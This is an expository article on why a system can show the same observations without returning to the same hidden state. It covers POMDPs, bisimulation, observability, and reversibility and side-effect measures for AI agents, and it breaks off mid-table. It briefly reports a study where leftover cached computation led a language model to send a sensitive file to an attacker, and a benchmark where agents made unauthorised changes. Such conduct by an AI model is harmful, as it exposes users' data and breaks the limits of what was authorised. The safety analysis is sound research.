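# Returning to the same observation without restoring the same underlying state

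## State, observation and the gap between them

A system can look the same as it did before without being in the same underlying state. A part may have worn down, or someone may have learned something, even though everything observable has gone back to what it was. Whoever checks whether an undo worked usually has only observations to go on, such as a sensor reading or the answer to a database query.

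Suppose a cart moves between two rooms, A and B. It starts in A with a wear count of 0. Each crossing adds 1 to the count, and once the count reaches 3, the cart can no longer cross. An observer can see only which room the cart is in, not the count.

| Moment | Room and wear count | Reading | Crossings left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (A,0) | A | 3 |
| After one crossing | (B,1) | B | 2 |
| After two crossings | (A,2) | A | 1 |
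| After three crossings | (B,3) | B | 0 |

After a trip to B and back, the reading is A again. But a cart that could make three crossings at the start can now make only one, which would leave it stuck in B.

### States, observations and the two standard models

The *state* of a system is everything about it that affects what it will do next, whether or not anyone can see it. The cart's state is the pair of room and wear count. An *observation* is what a given agent or checker receives from the state through its sensors, logs or queries. The *observation function* maps each state to an observation. For the cart, it keeps the room and drops the wear count, so (A,0) and (A,2) both become A. States that produce the same observation are *aliased*, and the wear count, which is missing from the observation, is a *hidden variable*. Which states are aliased and which variables are hidden depends on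 the observer. If the checker could also read a wear counter on the axle, the cart would have no aliased states.

The usual mathematical model of an agent acting on a changing system is the Markov decision process (MDP). Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, define it by a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function T(s, a, s′) that gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and a reward function R(s, a). "Markov" means that the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action. The agent in an MDP always knows which state it is in. The cart can be modelled as an MDP with eight states and two actions, "cross" and "wait", where every transition probability is 0 or 1.

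A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, adds a set of observations and an observation function O(s′, a, o), which gives the probability of receiving observation o after action a leads to state s′. The agent receives o but never s′. The cart is a simple case because its sensor makes no errors. *Scaling Observation-aware Planning in Uncertain Domains* (2026) uses this noiseless form, in which each state has exactly one observation, and a single observation can't distinguish the states that share it. *Fast exploration and learning of latent graphs with aliased observations* (2023) likewise treats aliasing as a special case of the POMDP.

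*Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (2021) requires states with the same observation to have the same available actions, since an agent could otherwise tell them apart by looking at its options. The command to cross must therefore still be available when the cart is worn out. If the agent gives it at (B,3), the cart stays where it is.

Treating the reading as if it were the state breaks the Markov property for the cart, because "cross" from room B leads to A on the first visit and nowhere on the second, and only the past explains the difference. In *Reinforcement Learning*, Kaelbling, Littman and Moore describe an agent that is trying to get from an office to a printer and may end up in either of two places that both look like "hall" but require opposite moves. Any fixed rule from reading to move takes an infinite number of steps on average. Choosing at random, with east about 60%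 of the time, at least gets the agent out of the hall. They argue that to behave well across many environments, an agent needs memory of what it has done and seen.

### History and belief

That memory is the *history*, the sequence of observations and actions so far. For the cart's round trip, the history is A, cross, B, cross, A. It includes actions, even though the agent chose them itself, because they may change the unobserved part of the state, as Baisero explains in *Partially Observable Control & Stateful Partially Observable RL (PORL)*. Actions also affect what an observation means. The agent learns nothing new from a second B if it waited after the first, but if it tried to cross, the second B means the cart is finished.

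A single reading doesn't reveal the wear count, but anyone who knows the starting state and has the full history can work it out by counting crossings. An inspector who arrives later without the log needs a *belief*, which in this literature means a probability distribution over states. If the inspector finds the cart in A, knows that it left the workshop as (A,0), and thinks it equally likely that the cart has since made one round trip or none, the belief is 1/2 on (A,0) and 1/2 on (A,2). The inspector therefore assigns probability 1/2 to the cart being back in its original state, and looking at the room again will not change that probability.

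Now the inspector sends the cart to B to see whether it still works. Both candidate states allow the crossing, so the reading is B either way, and the belief becomes 1/2 on (B,1) and 1/2 on (B,3). The crossing gave no information about wear and used up some of what was left. Only a further attempt to cross would distinguish the two cases.

In general the update follows from Bayes' rule. After action a and observation o, the new probability of state s′ is

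b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) · Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / Pr(o | a, b).

The sum carries the old belief forward through the action, the factor O gives more weight to states that make the observation likely, and the denominator rescales the result so that it adds up to 1. Kaelbling and colleagues give an example with a row of four squares, in which the third is a goal and the other three look identical. A move goes the intended way with probability 0.9 and the opposite way otherwise, and an agent that meets the end of the row stays put. The agent starts with probability 1/3 on each non-goal square, moves east and does not see the goal. Squares two and four each end up with weight 0.3 and square one with about 0.067, which rescale to 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10. After another move east, still without the goal, the last square has probability 0.736. The three non-goal squares still look identical, but the agent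 now has a fairly good idea of where it is. It never becomes certain, because any of its moves might have failed.

A correctly computed belief contains all the information the history provides about the current state, so an agent that keeps its belief up to date can discard the log. But computing the belief requires the transition model T and the observation model O. An inspector who has never heard of wheel wear will give it zero probability and compute a confident but wrong belief, even from a perfect log.

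### Three things "restored" can mean

Saying that the cart is restored may mean that it gives the same reading as before, that it is in the same state, or that it will behave the same way in future. The round trip restores only the reading. Restoring the state would take a mechanic, because none of the cart's own actions can lower the count. Same future behaviour means that every sequence of actions has the same probability of leading to each outcome as before.

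Being in the same state guarantees the same future behaviour, because the state by definition includes whatever affects it, but different states can also lead to the same behaviour. If the cart carried its wear on two wheels and only the total mattered, two units of wear on the left wheel alone would be a different state from two units on the right alone, yet the cart would behave the same way in both. There seems little reason to turn one into the other. For many purposes, then, it is enough to restore the future behaviour. Restoring the identical state is a stricter requirement that guarantees this, while a matching reading guarantees neither the same state nor the same future behaviour.

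Even restoring the earlier state exactly can be wrong if other people have made changes in the meantime. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, tested undo procedures for actions AI agents take with software tools. In one trial, an agent created a database table, a later writer added a row to it, and the undo dropped the table. This returned the database to its exact original contents but also deleted the later writer's row.

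### What stays behind

A *residue* is a difference that survives an apparent restoration. The cart's residue is wear, as is the residue of a paper clip that someone bends open and then back. The clip still looks like a paper clip, but it will snap sooner. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (Shaik and Venkataraman, 2026) is a set of simulated tasks for robots that learn without human resets. It includes a metal wire that stays deformed once the robot has bent it too far, and a four-legged robot whose joints lock permanently from motor fatigue.

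A car that is back in its garage has less fuel than when it left. A definition of state can easily leave out spent resources of this kind. *Revisable by Design* (2026), a theory of how language-model agents can revise work in progress, splits the agent's state into its information and the condition of the outside world. It excludes elapsed time and tokens (the word fragments in which such models read and write) because it treats them as sunk costs with no bearing on rollback decisions. That is reasonable if the budget is unlimited, but under a cap, the tokens already used determine how much the agent can still do, so they belong in the state as defined above.

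An object can return to its earlier state while people's beliefs remain changed. If someone steams open a letter, reads it and reseals it, the envelope is as it was, but the reader now knows what the letter says. Waghmare and Sufi point out that a deleted public message may remain known to those who read it.

Software keeps variables that its users rarely think about. If a user deletes the latest invoice in a program that never reuses numbers, the next invoice will still skip one. Waghmare and Sufi found a similar case in the SQLite database engine, where creating a table with automatic numbering and then dropping it left an empty internal bookkeeping table. Such leftovers can be harmful. In *Aborted but Not Forgotten*, Zhang and Yang (2026) removed a rejected step from a language model's transcript but kept the model's cached computations from that step. In 25 of 63 test cases, the cache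 alone led the model to send a sensitive file to an attacker.

### Why the gap matters for safety

Much safety practice assumes that an action is acceptable if someone can undo it. *Leave no Trace* (Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues, 2017) applies this idea to robots, arguing that reversible sequences of actions are safe because one can always undo them. Its method trains a second policy to reset the robot after each attempt, and in the locomotion experiments that policy earns a large reward when the robot stands upright. This works well in a simulator where joints do not wear out, but a real robot with a strained knee can also stand upright and would earn the same reward. Learned estimates of reversibility have the same problem when their inputs omit part of the state. *There Is No Turning Back* (Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues, 2021), for example, obtains such estimates by training a model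 to put events in chronological order.

Shaik and Venkataraman avoid this problem by using the simulator to check whether the starting conditions can be recovered. Their procedure saves the complete simulated state, including velocities and contact data, searches from there for a way back to the starting conditions, and then reloads the saved state. Nobody can save a physical robot's complete state this way.

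Undo functions in software come closer to restoring the underlying state, but they recover only what someone arranged to save. In *Safe to Resume?*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) call the set of saved components the recovery boundary, and note that the outside world doesn't change back when an agent rolls back. Undo can also miss state inside the software itself. Waghmare and Sufi tested this in Git, the version-control system that most programmers use, by running the documented undo for a commit made in the middle of a merge. It restored the branch, the staged changes and the files, but not the markers recording that a merge was under way.

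Checks for unwanted side effects often compare end points too. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), a benchmark of business workflows, compares the final database with a target version in all 507 of its cases. This strict test catches duplicate records and changes to unrelated objects, but it cannot detect effects on anything the database does not store.

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) argues for judging the record of what the agent did along the way. Across 2,211 runs by 11 models on email, calendar and ticket tasks, 12.8% of the runs that met the user's goal also made a change the user had not authorised. Many of these runs involve ambiguous requests, for which the benchmark sets no goal that a run could fail and counts any change as a violation. On the unambiguous tasks the share is 4.1%. The goal conditions also cover only part of the final state, so a fuller comparison of final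 states would presumably have caught some of the remaining violations. Still, the approach carries over to the cart, whose wear can be inferred from the log of crossings but not from the room.

The danger is that people treat a passed check as permission for the next action. A supervisor who approves each round trip because the previous one ended with the cart safely in A will approve another, and this time the cart will stop in B.

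Comparing readings can also show a difference when the state has been restored exactly. *Perseus* (2011), a paper on planning in POMDPs, traces partial observability to two sources: several states may give the same reading, and one state may give several readings because sensors are noisy. Baisero uses a model of a crying baby that shows both errors. Feeding always ends the baby's hunger, but a baby that is not hungry still cries 10% of the time, and a hungry one is quiet 20% of the time. A parent who takes silence as proof that the baby is no longer hungry will wrongly conclude that one in ten successful feedings failed, and will miss hunger in one in five hungry babies.

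Repeating an observation helps with noise. If the baby's condition doesn't change and the errors in the readings are independent, taking the majority of three readings cuts those error rates to about 3% and 10%. But repeated readings can't distinguish the cart's states (A,0) and (A,2), because both give A every time.

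## When two states count as the same

Driving the cart, unlike reading the room again, will separate (A,0) from (A,2). Whether two states count as the same therefore depends on what a checker may do as well as on what it can see. A *test* is a sequence of actions whose resulting observations may tell two states apart, and its length is the number of actions in it. Two states can be the same in four senses, each stricter than the one before:

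- They give the same observation now.
- They are *k-step equivalent*: they give the same observation now and the same results on every test of up to k actions.
- They are *test-equivalent*: they give the same observation now and the same results on every test of any length.
- They are the identical state.

Where chance plays a part, "the same results" means the same probability for every possible sequence of observations.

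One crossing takes the cart to B from both (A,0) and (A,2), and waiting leaves it in A, so these states are 1-step equivalent. A second crossing returns the fresh cart to A but leaves the worn one standing in B, so they are not 2-step equivalent. The table covers all four states that read A. (An odd count in A is possible if the cart started out in B.)

| Longest test allowed | Groups the checker cannot split |
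|---|---|
| Reading only | (A,0), (A,1), (A,2), (A,3) together |
| 1 action | (A,0), (A,1), (A,2) together; (A,3) alone |
| 2 actions | (A,0), (A,1) together; (A,2) alone; (A,3) alone |
| 3 actions | every state alone |

The states that read B can be told apart in the same way, so no two of the cart's states are test-equivalent. In the two-wheel variant, where only the total wear matters, a state with two units of wear on the left wheel is test-equivalent to a state with two units on the right, although the two states are not identical.

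A checker can stop lengthening its tests once an extra action splits no group. Suppose tests of k + 1 actions separate no more states than tests of k actions. Any action then takes two states in the same group to states that k actions cannot separate. By assumption, k + 1 actions cannot separate those states either, so k + 2 actions cannot separate the original pair. This argument repeats for every greater length. A system with n states has at most n groups, so tests of n − 1 actions are always enough. The same bound holds for random systems, but the proof needs linear algebra. Because n counts hidden states, it can be very large. If the wheels lasted 10,000 crossings instead of 3, telling (A,0) from (A,2) would take 9,999 crossings.

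### A state as a list of predictions

A checker that can only get test results might describe a state by those results and leave out the hidden variables. Singh, James and Rudary (2012), in *Predictive State Representations*, build models this way. Their tests specify observations as well as actions, and the prediction for a test is the probability that those actions produce those observations. The predictions can be arranged in a table with a row for every possible history and a column for every possible test. The table is infinite, but often a few columns are enough to compute all the others as weighted sums. The tests in those columns are called *core tests*, and their predictions serve as the state.

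A cart that leaves the workshop as (A,0) can reach four states, and four core tests describe it completely:

| State | Wait, read A | Cross, read A | Cross, read B | Cross, read B, cross, read A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (A,0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (B,1) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| (A,2) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| (B,3) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The rows for (A,0) and (A,2) differ only in the last column, the only one with two crossings. An inspector who gives each of these states probability 1/2 predicts 1, 0, 1 and 1/2. Predictions for other tests follow by arithmetic. For example, the probability of waiting and reading B is the second column plus the third minus the first.

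This model has no term for wear, so someone could in principle learn it from driving records without guessing what is hidden inside the cart. A POMDP with n states never needs more than n core tests. But Singh and colleagues point to a system with only three core tests that no POMDP with finitely many states can reproduce. Predictive models can cover such systems because their weights can be negative, unlike a POMDP's parameters, which are probabilities.

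### Bisimulation

Another approach compares two states by where they lead. *Equivalence Relations in Fully and Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, by Castro, Panangaden and Precup, defines two states of an MDP as *bisimilar* if every action gives both the same immediate reward and the same probability of moving into each class of bisimilar states. Although this definition refers to itself, a procedure can find the classes. It first groups states with the same immediate rewards, then splits any group whose members lead to different groups under the same action, and repeats until no group splits. The cart's first table above comes from this procedure, with room readings in place of rewards. In a system without randomness, two states are bisimilar exactly when they are test-equivalent.

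When processes are random, two states can lead to the same payments with the same probabilities and still not be bisimilar. Castro and colleagues describe two processes that both pay 0, then 1, and then either 1 forever or 2 forever with equal probability. The final payment is determined at the first step in one process and at the second step in the other. Their starting states are not bisimilar because, after one step, only the first process has a fixed future. A scratch card and a ticket for next week's draw can differ in the same way, even if their odds and prizes are identical, because the scratch card's result is already printed under the coating.

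For partially observable systems, Castro and colleagues define a strong and a weak version of bisimilarity between beliefs instead of states. The strong version requires that the two updated beliefs again be bisimilar after each action and observation. Two beliefs meet this condition exactly when they give equal results on all tests, provided that rewards count among the results. The weak version requires only that each observation and each class of updated belief be equally likely from both beliefs. Suppose one machine is equally likely to show a red light followed by a high tone or a blue light followed by a low tone. A second machine differs only in pairing red with low and blue with high. The weak version counts the machines as the same because it doesn't require the same tone to follow each light, although a two-step test would expose the difference.

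### Linear systems

Control engineers can use a simple calculation to tell whether a hidden variable in a linear system ever affects the readings. The state of such a system is a list of n numbers x that changes by x(k+1) = Ax(k) + Bu(k), where u is the input, and the sensor reports y(k) = Cx(k). The calculation stacks C, CA, CA², …, CAⁿ⁻¹ into one matrix. The system is *observable*, meaning that inputs and readings determine the starting state, exactly when this matrix has rank n. Otherwise the state can shift in some directions without changing any reading, and these directions form the *unobservable subspace*. *Lectures on Dynamic Systems and Control*, by Dahleh, Dahleh and Verghese, gives the theorem that readings at n successive moments are enough, because whatever is unobservable over n steps is unobservable over any number of steps.

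Take a coasting motor. Let x₁ be its speed, which halves at every step, and x₂ the total distance it has run, which grows by x₁ at every step. The sensor reports only speed. Then

A = [0.5 0; 1 1], C = [1 0], CA = [0.5 0],

where the semicolon separates the rows of A. The stacked matrix has rows (1, 0) and (0.5, 0), so its rank is 1 when observability requires 2. The unobservable subspace consists of all changes to x₂ alone. A motor that starts at (8, 0) passes through (4, 8), (2, 12) and (1, 14), while one that starts at (8, 5) passes through (4, 13), (2, 17) and (1, 19). The sensor reports 8, 4, 2, 1 for both, and it will go on reporting the same speed for both.

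Now suppose that past use slows the motor a little, so that the next speed is 0.5x₁ − 0.1x₂. CA becomes (0.5, −0.1) and the rank rises to 2. The second reading is now 4 for the new motor and 3.5 for the used one, and the checker can calculate the earlier use as (0.5 × 8 − 3.5)/0.1 = 5. Sensor readings can reveal a hidden variable if it affects them, even indirectly.

In a linear system, no choice of input reveals a hidden difference between states. As Lall notes in *Observability and state estimation*, the effect of a known input can be subtracted from the readings. The cart is different because crossing reveals its wear and waiting never does. The rank calculation also depends on the accuracy of the linear model. If a bearing runs perfectly for 1,000 turns and then seizes, a linear model fitted to the first 900 turns would probably leave it out, because the bearing has no effect on speed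 until it fails.

The timing of readings also matters. Dahleh and colleagues find that an oscillator's velocity is unobservable when a sensor samples its position every half period, or at any whole multiple of that interval. If you photograph a pendulum with a two-second period once a second, starting as it swings through the middle, every picture will show it hanging straight down, just like a pendulum at rest. More pictures at the same interval won't distinguish the two, but pictures taken every 0.7 seconds will.

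### Why no cleverer check can help

Suppose a checker may take up to k actions. It can choose each one in the light of what it has seen so far, and it can toss coins. At the end it has a transcript of actions and observations, and some rule turns the transcript into "restored" or "not restored". The probability of a given transcript from state s is

Pr(a₁o₁ … aₖoₖ | s) = [π(a₁) · π(a₂ | a₁o₁) · …] × Pr(o₁ … oₖ | s, a₁ … aₖ),

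where π gives the probabilities of the checker's own choices. The bracket depends on the transcript but not on the state. If s and t are k-step equivalent, the last factor is also the same for both. Every transcript is then equally likely from s and from t, and so is every verdict. A check that passes 99% of properly restored systems will also pass 99% of systems in any damaged state that its tests cannot separate from the restored one.

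Better statistics or a more capable model for reading the transcripts would not help, because nothing in the transcripts distinguishes the two states. Lall draws the same conclusion about unobservable linear systems, where "no signal processing of any kind" can recover the state. The only remedies are to give the checker more actions, better sensors or information from before the check began.

Exact equivalence is rare in noisy systems, but the argument still holds approximately for states that are nearly equivalent. The *total variation distance* between the two sets of transcripts is the largest difference in any event's probability, so the pass rates can't differ by more than this distance. *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes* (Ferns, Panangaden and Precup, 2012) turns bisimulation into a measure of how similar two states are. *On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace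 Equivalence* (Bian and Abate, 2017) shows that approximate bisimulation gives a tight upper bound on the total variation distance over a fixed number of steps. This distance can grow with the number of steps. If one wheel seizes with probability 1% at each crossing and another with probability 2%, the pass rates of a check based on a single crossing can differ by at most one percentage point, but over 50 crossings the gap can reach 24 points.

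Even when tests can separate every pair of states, a checker may be unable to find out which state it was given. Moore proved this in 1956 for simple machines. *Inexhaustible uncertainty* explains that an experiment that answers one question about the starting state can change the machine so that another question can no longer be answered. Suppose a sealed box holds a flare with a red cord, a flare with a blue cord, or a spent flare, and both cords are always visible. The right cord fires a live flare and the wrong one ruins it. For any two of these cases, pulling one of the cords would tell them apart. But if the inspector pulls red and nothing happens, the box may have held a blue flare or a spent one, and now it holds a spent one either way. The inspector knows the present state but can no longer learn the earlier one. Driving the cart until it stops does reveal how many crossings it had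 left, but it uses them all.

### Why an undetectable difference can still matter

A difference that one checker cannot detect can still do harm. The proof covers only one checker with one set of sensors and a limited number of actions. A checker who may cross only once cannot distinguish (A,0) from (A,2), even though a mechanic could by reading a counter on the axle, and the next driver, who needs two crossings, will be stranded in B. So a statement that two states are equivalent is incomplete unless it specifies the observer, the tests and their length.

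Test-equivalent states, which match on tests of every length, can still differ in reward. *Reconciling Rewards with Predictive State Representations* (Baisero and Amato, 2021) gives an example in which an agent moves along a corridor of five cells, earning 1 for picking up a load at one end and 1 for dropping it at the other. The agent can see whether it is at the loading end, at the unloading end or in between, but not whether it is carrying a load. Carrying a load doesn't affect its movements or readings, so the loaded and unloaded states in any given cell are test-equivalent and differ only in reward. This is a counterexample to the claim in *Closing the Learning-Planning Loop with Predictive State Representations* (2009) that knowing the expected outcomes of all possible tests means knowing everything there is to know about the state.

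A model that keeps only test predictions has to merge the two states, and its closest approximation to the true reward is 0.5 for being at either end, loaded or not. Under that reward, the best plan is to go to one end and stay there. In simulations, this plan earned an average of 0.6 under the real rewards, against 4.5 for the best policy and 1.2 for moving at random. Baisero and Amato checked 63 small planning problems, most of them from a standard collection, and found 8 with rewards that test predictions cannot express exactly. They could solve 6 of those 8, and in 5 of the 6 the plan based on test predictions did worse than the best policy. Researchers invented all of these problems, so the results are little evidence of how often this happens in practice. But they do show that a difference between states can matter to the person who set the task without affecting any reading the agent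 receives.

One remedy is to add expected rewards to the list of predictions. Whoever writes the restoration criterion must then decide which hidden differences should be given a value.

### When remembering the history helps

The corridor agent can work out whether it is loaded by remembering which end it visited last, so its log distinguishes two states that none of its future tests can. This doesn't contradict the proof above, because the log contains information from before the check began. Reading an old log during a restoration check can therefore reveal a difference that no new experiment would.

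An agent can sometimes distinguish two states by experiment when its history isn't enough. Finney, Gardiol and colleagues (2013), in *The Thing That We Tried Didn't Work Very Well*, trained agents to pick up a green block after clearing away anything on top of it. In one version, the agent could see only the block it was focusing on. If it saw a red block and remembered having just looked up from the green one, it knew that the red block was in the way. But if it had instead used the command "focus on red", which picked a red block at random when there were several, it couldn't work out from its history, however long, which red block it was looking at. It could find out by looking down one block.

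The complete log determines the cart's wear because the starting state is known and only logged crossings add wear. If the starting state is unknown, a later observation that reveals the wear can take its place. The log no longer determines the wear if there is hidden randomness or if other people make unlogged changes. For example, suppose each crossing added 1 or 2 units of wear with equal probability. After a round trip from (A,0), the log would be the same in every case, but the cart would have one crossing left with probability 1/4 and none with probability 3/4.

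A log that covers only the last few steps is much less informative than a complete one. If the cart makes a round trip and then waits ten times, a log of the last ten steps shows it standing in A, just as it would if the cart had never moved. *Learning Markov State Abstractions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Allen, Parikh and colleagues, 2021) gives a four-state example with the same problem. If the agent repeats one action N times, it has to remember what it saw N + 1 steps ago to know where it is. No fixed window is long enough, but for the cart, a running count of crossings would be enough and would take almost no memory.

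### What would have happened otherwise

Two models can make the same predictions for every test and still differ on what would have happened if the agent had chosen another action. *Counterfactual equivalence for POMDPs, and underlying deterministic environments* (Armstrong, 2018) gives an example that amounts to a machine with two buttons, where the agent may press only one button, once. Either button turns on a light that is red or green with equal probability. In one model, each button has its own coin toss. In another, a single hidden toss made in advance determines the colour for both buttons. No agent can tell the models apart, because it sees only one light.

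Suppose the agent presses the left button and gets red. If each button has its own coin toss, the right button would have given green half the time, but if they share a toss, it would also have given red. Armstrong calls two models *counterfactually equivalent* if several agents could not tell them apart by pooling their observations, even when the same action in the same state at the same moment has the same result for all of them. Two agents who pressed different buttons would see different colours half the time under separate tosses and never under a shared one, so these models are equivalent but not counterfactually equivalent. Blaming the agent for the red light involves a claim about the button it did not press, which its own observations cannot settle.

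Armstrong also proves that, for any fixed number of turns, every POMDP has a counterfactually equivalent version in which all the randomness is in a hidden initial state and nothing after the start is random. The general construction can produce far more states than necessary (488,281,250 instead of 8 for a version of the button example), but it means that whether two states are identical depends on the model. Suppose someone reloads a saved robot simulation and the program draws new random numbers. The robot is back in its earlier state if the model has those draws happen later, but not if their outcomes are part of the state. Restoring the same odds is enough for most purposes, but an engineer who reruns the simulation without one action to see what that action changed also needs to restore the random seed.

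## Reversibility scores and side-effect penalties computed from observations

A restoration check is made after an agent has acted. Before acting, an agent needs to predict whether it could undo the action and how much the action would disturb. Between 2017 and 2021, researchers proposed several ways to compute such predictions. They defined most of them over states, but an agent with sensors has to work from readings, which changes the predictions for the cart.

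### Degree of reversibility

The *degree of reversibility* of an action is the highest probability, over all policies, of getting back to the earlier state after taking it. (A policy is a rule for choosing actions.) Grinsztajn and colleagues write it as

φ(s, a) = sup over π of Pr(the system is in s again at some later time | it is in s now and the agent takes a),

where π stands for the policy. A second version, φ_K, allows only K steps for the return. They call an action reversible if φ is 1 and irreversible if φ is 0, and without randomness no other value is possible. If a thrown ball comes back nine times in ten and is otherwise lost for good, throwing it has degree 0.9.

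This measure ignores the cost of undoing an action. *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (2026) defines reversal costs and examines whether an action can be undone within a budget k, so that an agent without an acceptable budget can turn to a human before acting. The paper covers fully observable planning, where the planner always knows the state.

On the cart, crossing from (A,0) has degree 0, because none of the cart's actions lowers the wear count. Now suppose someone asks only for the reading to come back. With a noiseless sensor, a cart that is back in its old state also gives its old reading. Every policy therefore restores the reading at least as often as it restores the state, and so does the best policy. The degree computed from readings can be too high but never too low. For the first crossing it is as wrong as it can be: the agent can always drive back to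 A, so the reading-based degree is 1 and the true degree is 0. (With a noisy sensor the error can go the other way as well, since a restored system may happen to give a different reading.)

Crossing from (A,2) leaves the cart stuck in B, so even the reading-based degree is 0. The same action at the same reading therefore has degree 1 in one crossing and 0 in the other, but a score that takes only the reading as input must give both crossings the same number.

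### Learning which event comes first

Computing φ exactly requires searching over all policies, which is rarely practical, so Grinsztajn and colleagues estimate it from recorded runs. If one event always comes before another in those runs, the transition from the first to the second is probably hard to reverse.

Their *precedence estimator* ψ(s, s′) works as follows. Take a long run under some policy π, pick at random a moment when the system is in s and a moment when it is in s′, and ask how likely it is that the s′ moment is the later one. The *empirical reversibility* of action a in state s, written φ̄_π(s, a), is the average of ψ(s′, s) over the states s′ that a can lead to. In other words, it measures how often s comes after the result of the action. The main theorem is

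φ̄_π(s, a) ≥ ½ φ_π(s, a),

where φ_π is the probability of returning under π itself and not under the best policy. The factor of one half comes from systems that go back and forth for ever. Each of the two states then comes second in half the pairs, so φ̄ is only 1/2 although a return is certain. If a return from s′ has probability α < 1 and the run visits both states only finitely often, the proof gives ψ(s′, s) ≥ α/(1 + α), which is at least α/2. A value of φ̄ near 0 therefore shows that a return under π is unlikely. The theorem offers no such guarantee for high values.

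It also reveals little about undo procedures that π rarely carries out. If π takes every action with probability at least ρ, then φ̄_π is at least ρᴷ/2 times φ_K. In Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player can push boxes but not pull them, Grinsztajn and colleagues show a push that takes at least 17 moves to undo. For a player choosing at random among four moves, this lower bound is about 3 in 100 billion, so a push that can be undone could appear irreversible.

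In practice, a neural network learns to tell which of two shuffled observations from the same run came first, so nobody has to label the data. One use of the resulting reversibility estimate is to subtract a penalty from the agent's reward when a transition looks hard to reverse. The other is to reject any action whose estimated reversibility is below a threshold and draw another.

In Cartpole, where the agent moves a small cart to balance a pole, an agent whose only reward was the irreversibility penalty learned to reach the maximum of 200 steps. In a version with a limit of 50,000 steps, an agent that moved at random under the rejection rule achieved "seemingly infinite scores", while two standard learning methods peaked at 1,152 and 2,801. The estimator had learned from random runs that lasted 20 steps on average. On a simulated lawn with a stone path, an agent with the rejection rule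 learned to reach its goal without ever stepping on the grass during training, though it learned more slowly. In Sokoban, an agent with the penalty consistently solved all 1,000 levels of the test set.

In each of these tasks, though, the observation shows the damage. The Cartpole agent receives the position, the angle and both velocities, and grass the agent has stepped on turns brown in the picture. If the grass had died at the root but stayed green, the network could have used only the agent's position.

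### What goes wrong with aliased readings

Grinsztajn and colleagues prove their bound for Markov states, and the proof relies on the Markov property. The cart's readings lack this property and are a counterexample to the bound.

If the policy is to cross at every step, starting from (A,0), the readings are A, B, A, and then B at every later step. A return to A is certain after the first crossing, so if the bound held for readings, crossing from A would have an empirical reversibility of at least 1/2. But in a log of the first four readings, A comes after B in one of the four pairs made up of an A and a B, which gives 0.25. In a log of 100 readings, it does so in one of 196 pairs, which gives about 0.005.

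The first crossing is irreversible, but its low score comes from the long wait in B at the end, not from the wear. The estimator also gives the drive back from B to A a score close to 1, although that drive wears the wheels just as much. In logs that stop before the cart is worn out, even the low score for the first crossing disappears. After a single round trip the readings are A, B, A, and A comes after B in one of two pairs, so the score is 1/2, the same as for a cart that never wears. The wear count would be ideal for training, because (A,0) comes before (A,2) in every run that contains both. But the network receives A for both states, so it can't learn their order.

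An earlier method, from *Learning the Arrow of Time* (Rahaman, Wolf and colleagues, 2019), has the same limitation. It fits a single number h to each state so that h tends to rise over time. According to the paper, breaking a hundred vases should raise h about a hundred times as much as breaking one. If h depends only on the room, the intermediate values cancel, and the total rise over a run is h(last room) − h(first room). A round trip therefore adds zero, whatever values h has.

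h also depends on which runs are recorded. Rahaman and colleagues point out that h would be reversed if it were learned from recordings of someone practising kintsugi, the Japanese art of repairing broken pottery, because broken vases come before repaired ones in those runs. They use random actions to avoid this.

Rahaman and colleagues also describe a hidden variable that makes a system look *less* reversible. A pendulum with friction slows down, and its motion has a clear direction in time because position and velocity leave out the microscopic processes behind the friction. This doesn't contradict the earlier inequality, because they are asking whether a film of the system would look odd played backwards, not whether an agent can get back to where it was.

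### Learned resets

*Leave no Trace* learns a second policy for resetting the robot. As Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) explain in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, a policy of this kind is rewarded for reaching states that are likely at the start of a run. Its value function predicts that reward, and the agent does not take an action that would make the value too low. In effect, the agent estimates how reversible its actions are, with the starting states as the target.

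The result then depends on what the reset reward measures. Suppose it rewards the reading A. The reset policy can get the full reward from (B,1) but none from (B,3), even though both states give the reading B. An agent trained only on carts with plenty of crossings left will give B a high value, so it will approve the third crossing as well as the first.

The reset also does damage. Driving home causes as much wear as driving out, so half the wear from a round trip comes from the return, which is supposed to make the trip safe. Resetting would also damage a robot arm that strains a joint each time it puts an object back.

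In *When to Ask for Help*, Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022) train an agent to recognise states it cannot recover from and to ask a person to step in when it enters one. If the cart's agent can recognise only what its readings show, it will ask for help at (B,3), once the cart has stopped. If the helper pushes the cart back to A without replacing the wheels, the state becomes (A,3), where the reading is right but the cart cannot cross again.

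### Penalties, baselines and offsetting

A rule against irreversible actions is too strict for many jobs. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an omelette, which nobody can make without breaking eggs. They therefore subtract a penalty from the task reward, so that the agent avoids a vase in its path but still breaks the eggs:

r(sₜ, aₜ) − β · d(sₜ₊₁; s′ₜ₊₁).

Here s′ is the *baseline*, the state with which the present one is compared, d measures the deviation from it, and β sets how much deviation matters. They compare three baselines:

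- The *starting state* is how things were when the agent began.
- The *inaction baseline* is how things would be now if the agent had done nothing since then.
- The *stepwise inaction baseline* is how things would be now if the agent had done nothing in place of its latest action only.

The measures of deviation use the *reachability* R(x; y), the largest expected value of γᴺ over all policies, where N is the number of steps from x to y and γ is a discount factor. When γ = 1, R(x; y) is the highest probability, over all policies, of ever reaching y from x.

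- *Unreachability* is 1 − R(s; s′), the difficulty of getting from the present state to the baseline.
- *Relative reachability* averages the loss of reachability over all states x: (1/|S|) Σₓ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0).
- *Attainable utility* takes a set of reward functions and averages |V(s′) − V(s)|, where V is the most reward the agent could collect from a state.

If the world changes only when the agent acts, unreachability with γ = 1 and the stepwise baseline equals 1 − φ(s, a) on average. The degree of reversibility is therefore a special case of this scheme.

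Krakovna and colleagues tested the combinations in small grid worlds, each built to expose one bad incentive. They scaled the scores so that the best behaviour scored 1 and the unwanted behaviour scored 0, and averaged them over 20 runs.

| World | Unwanted behaviour | Where it appeared |
|---|---|---|
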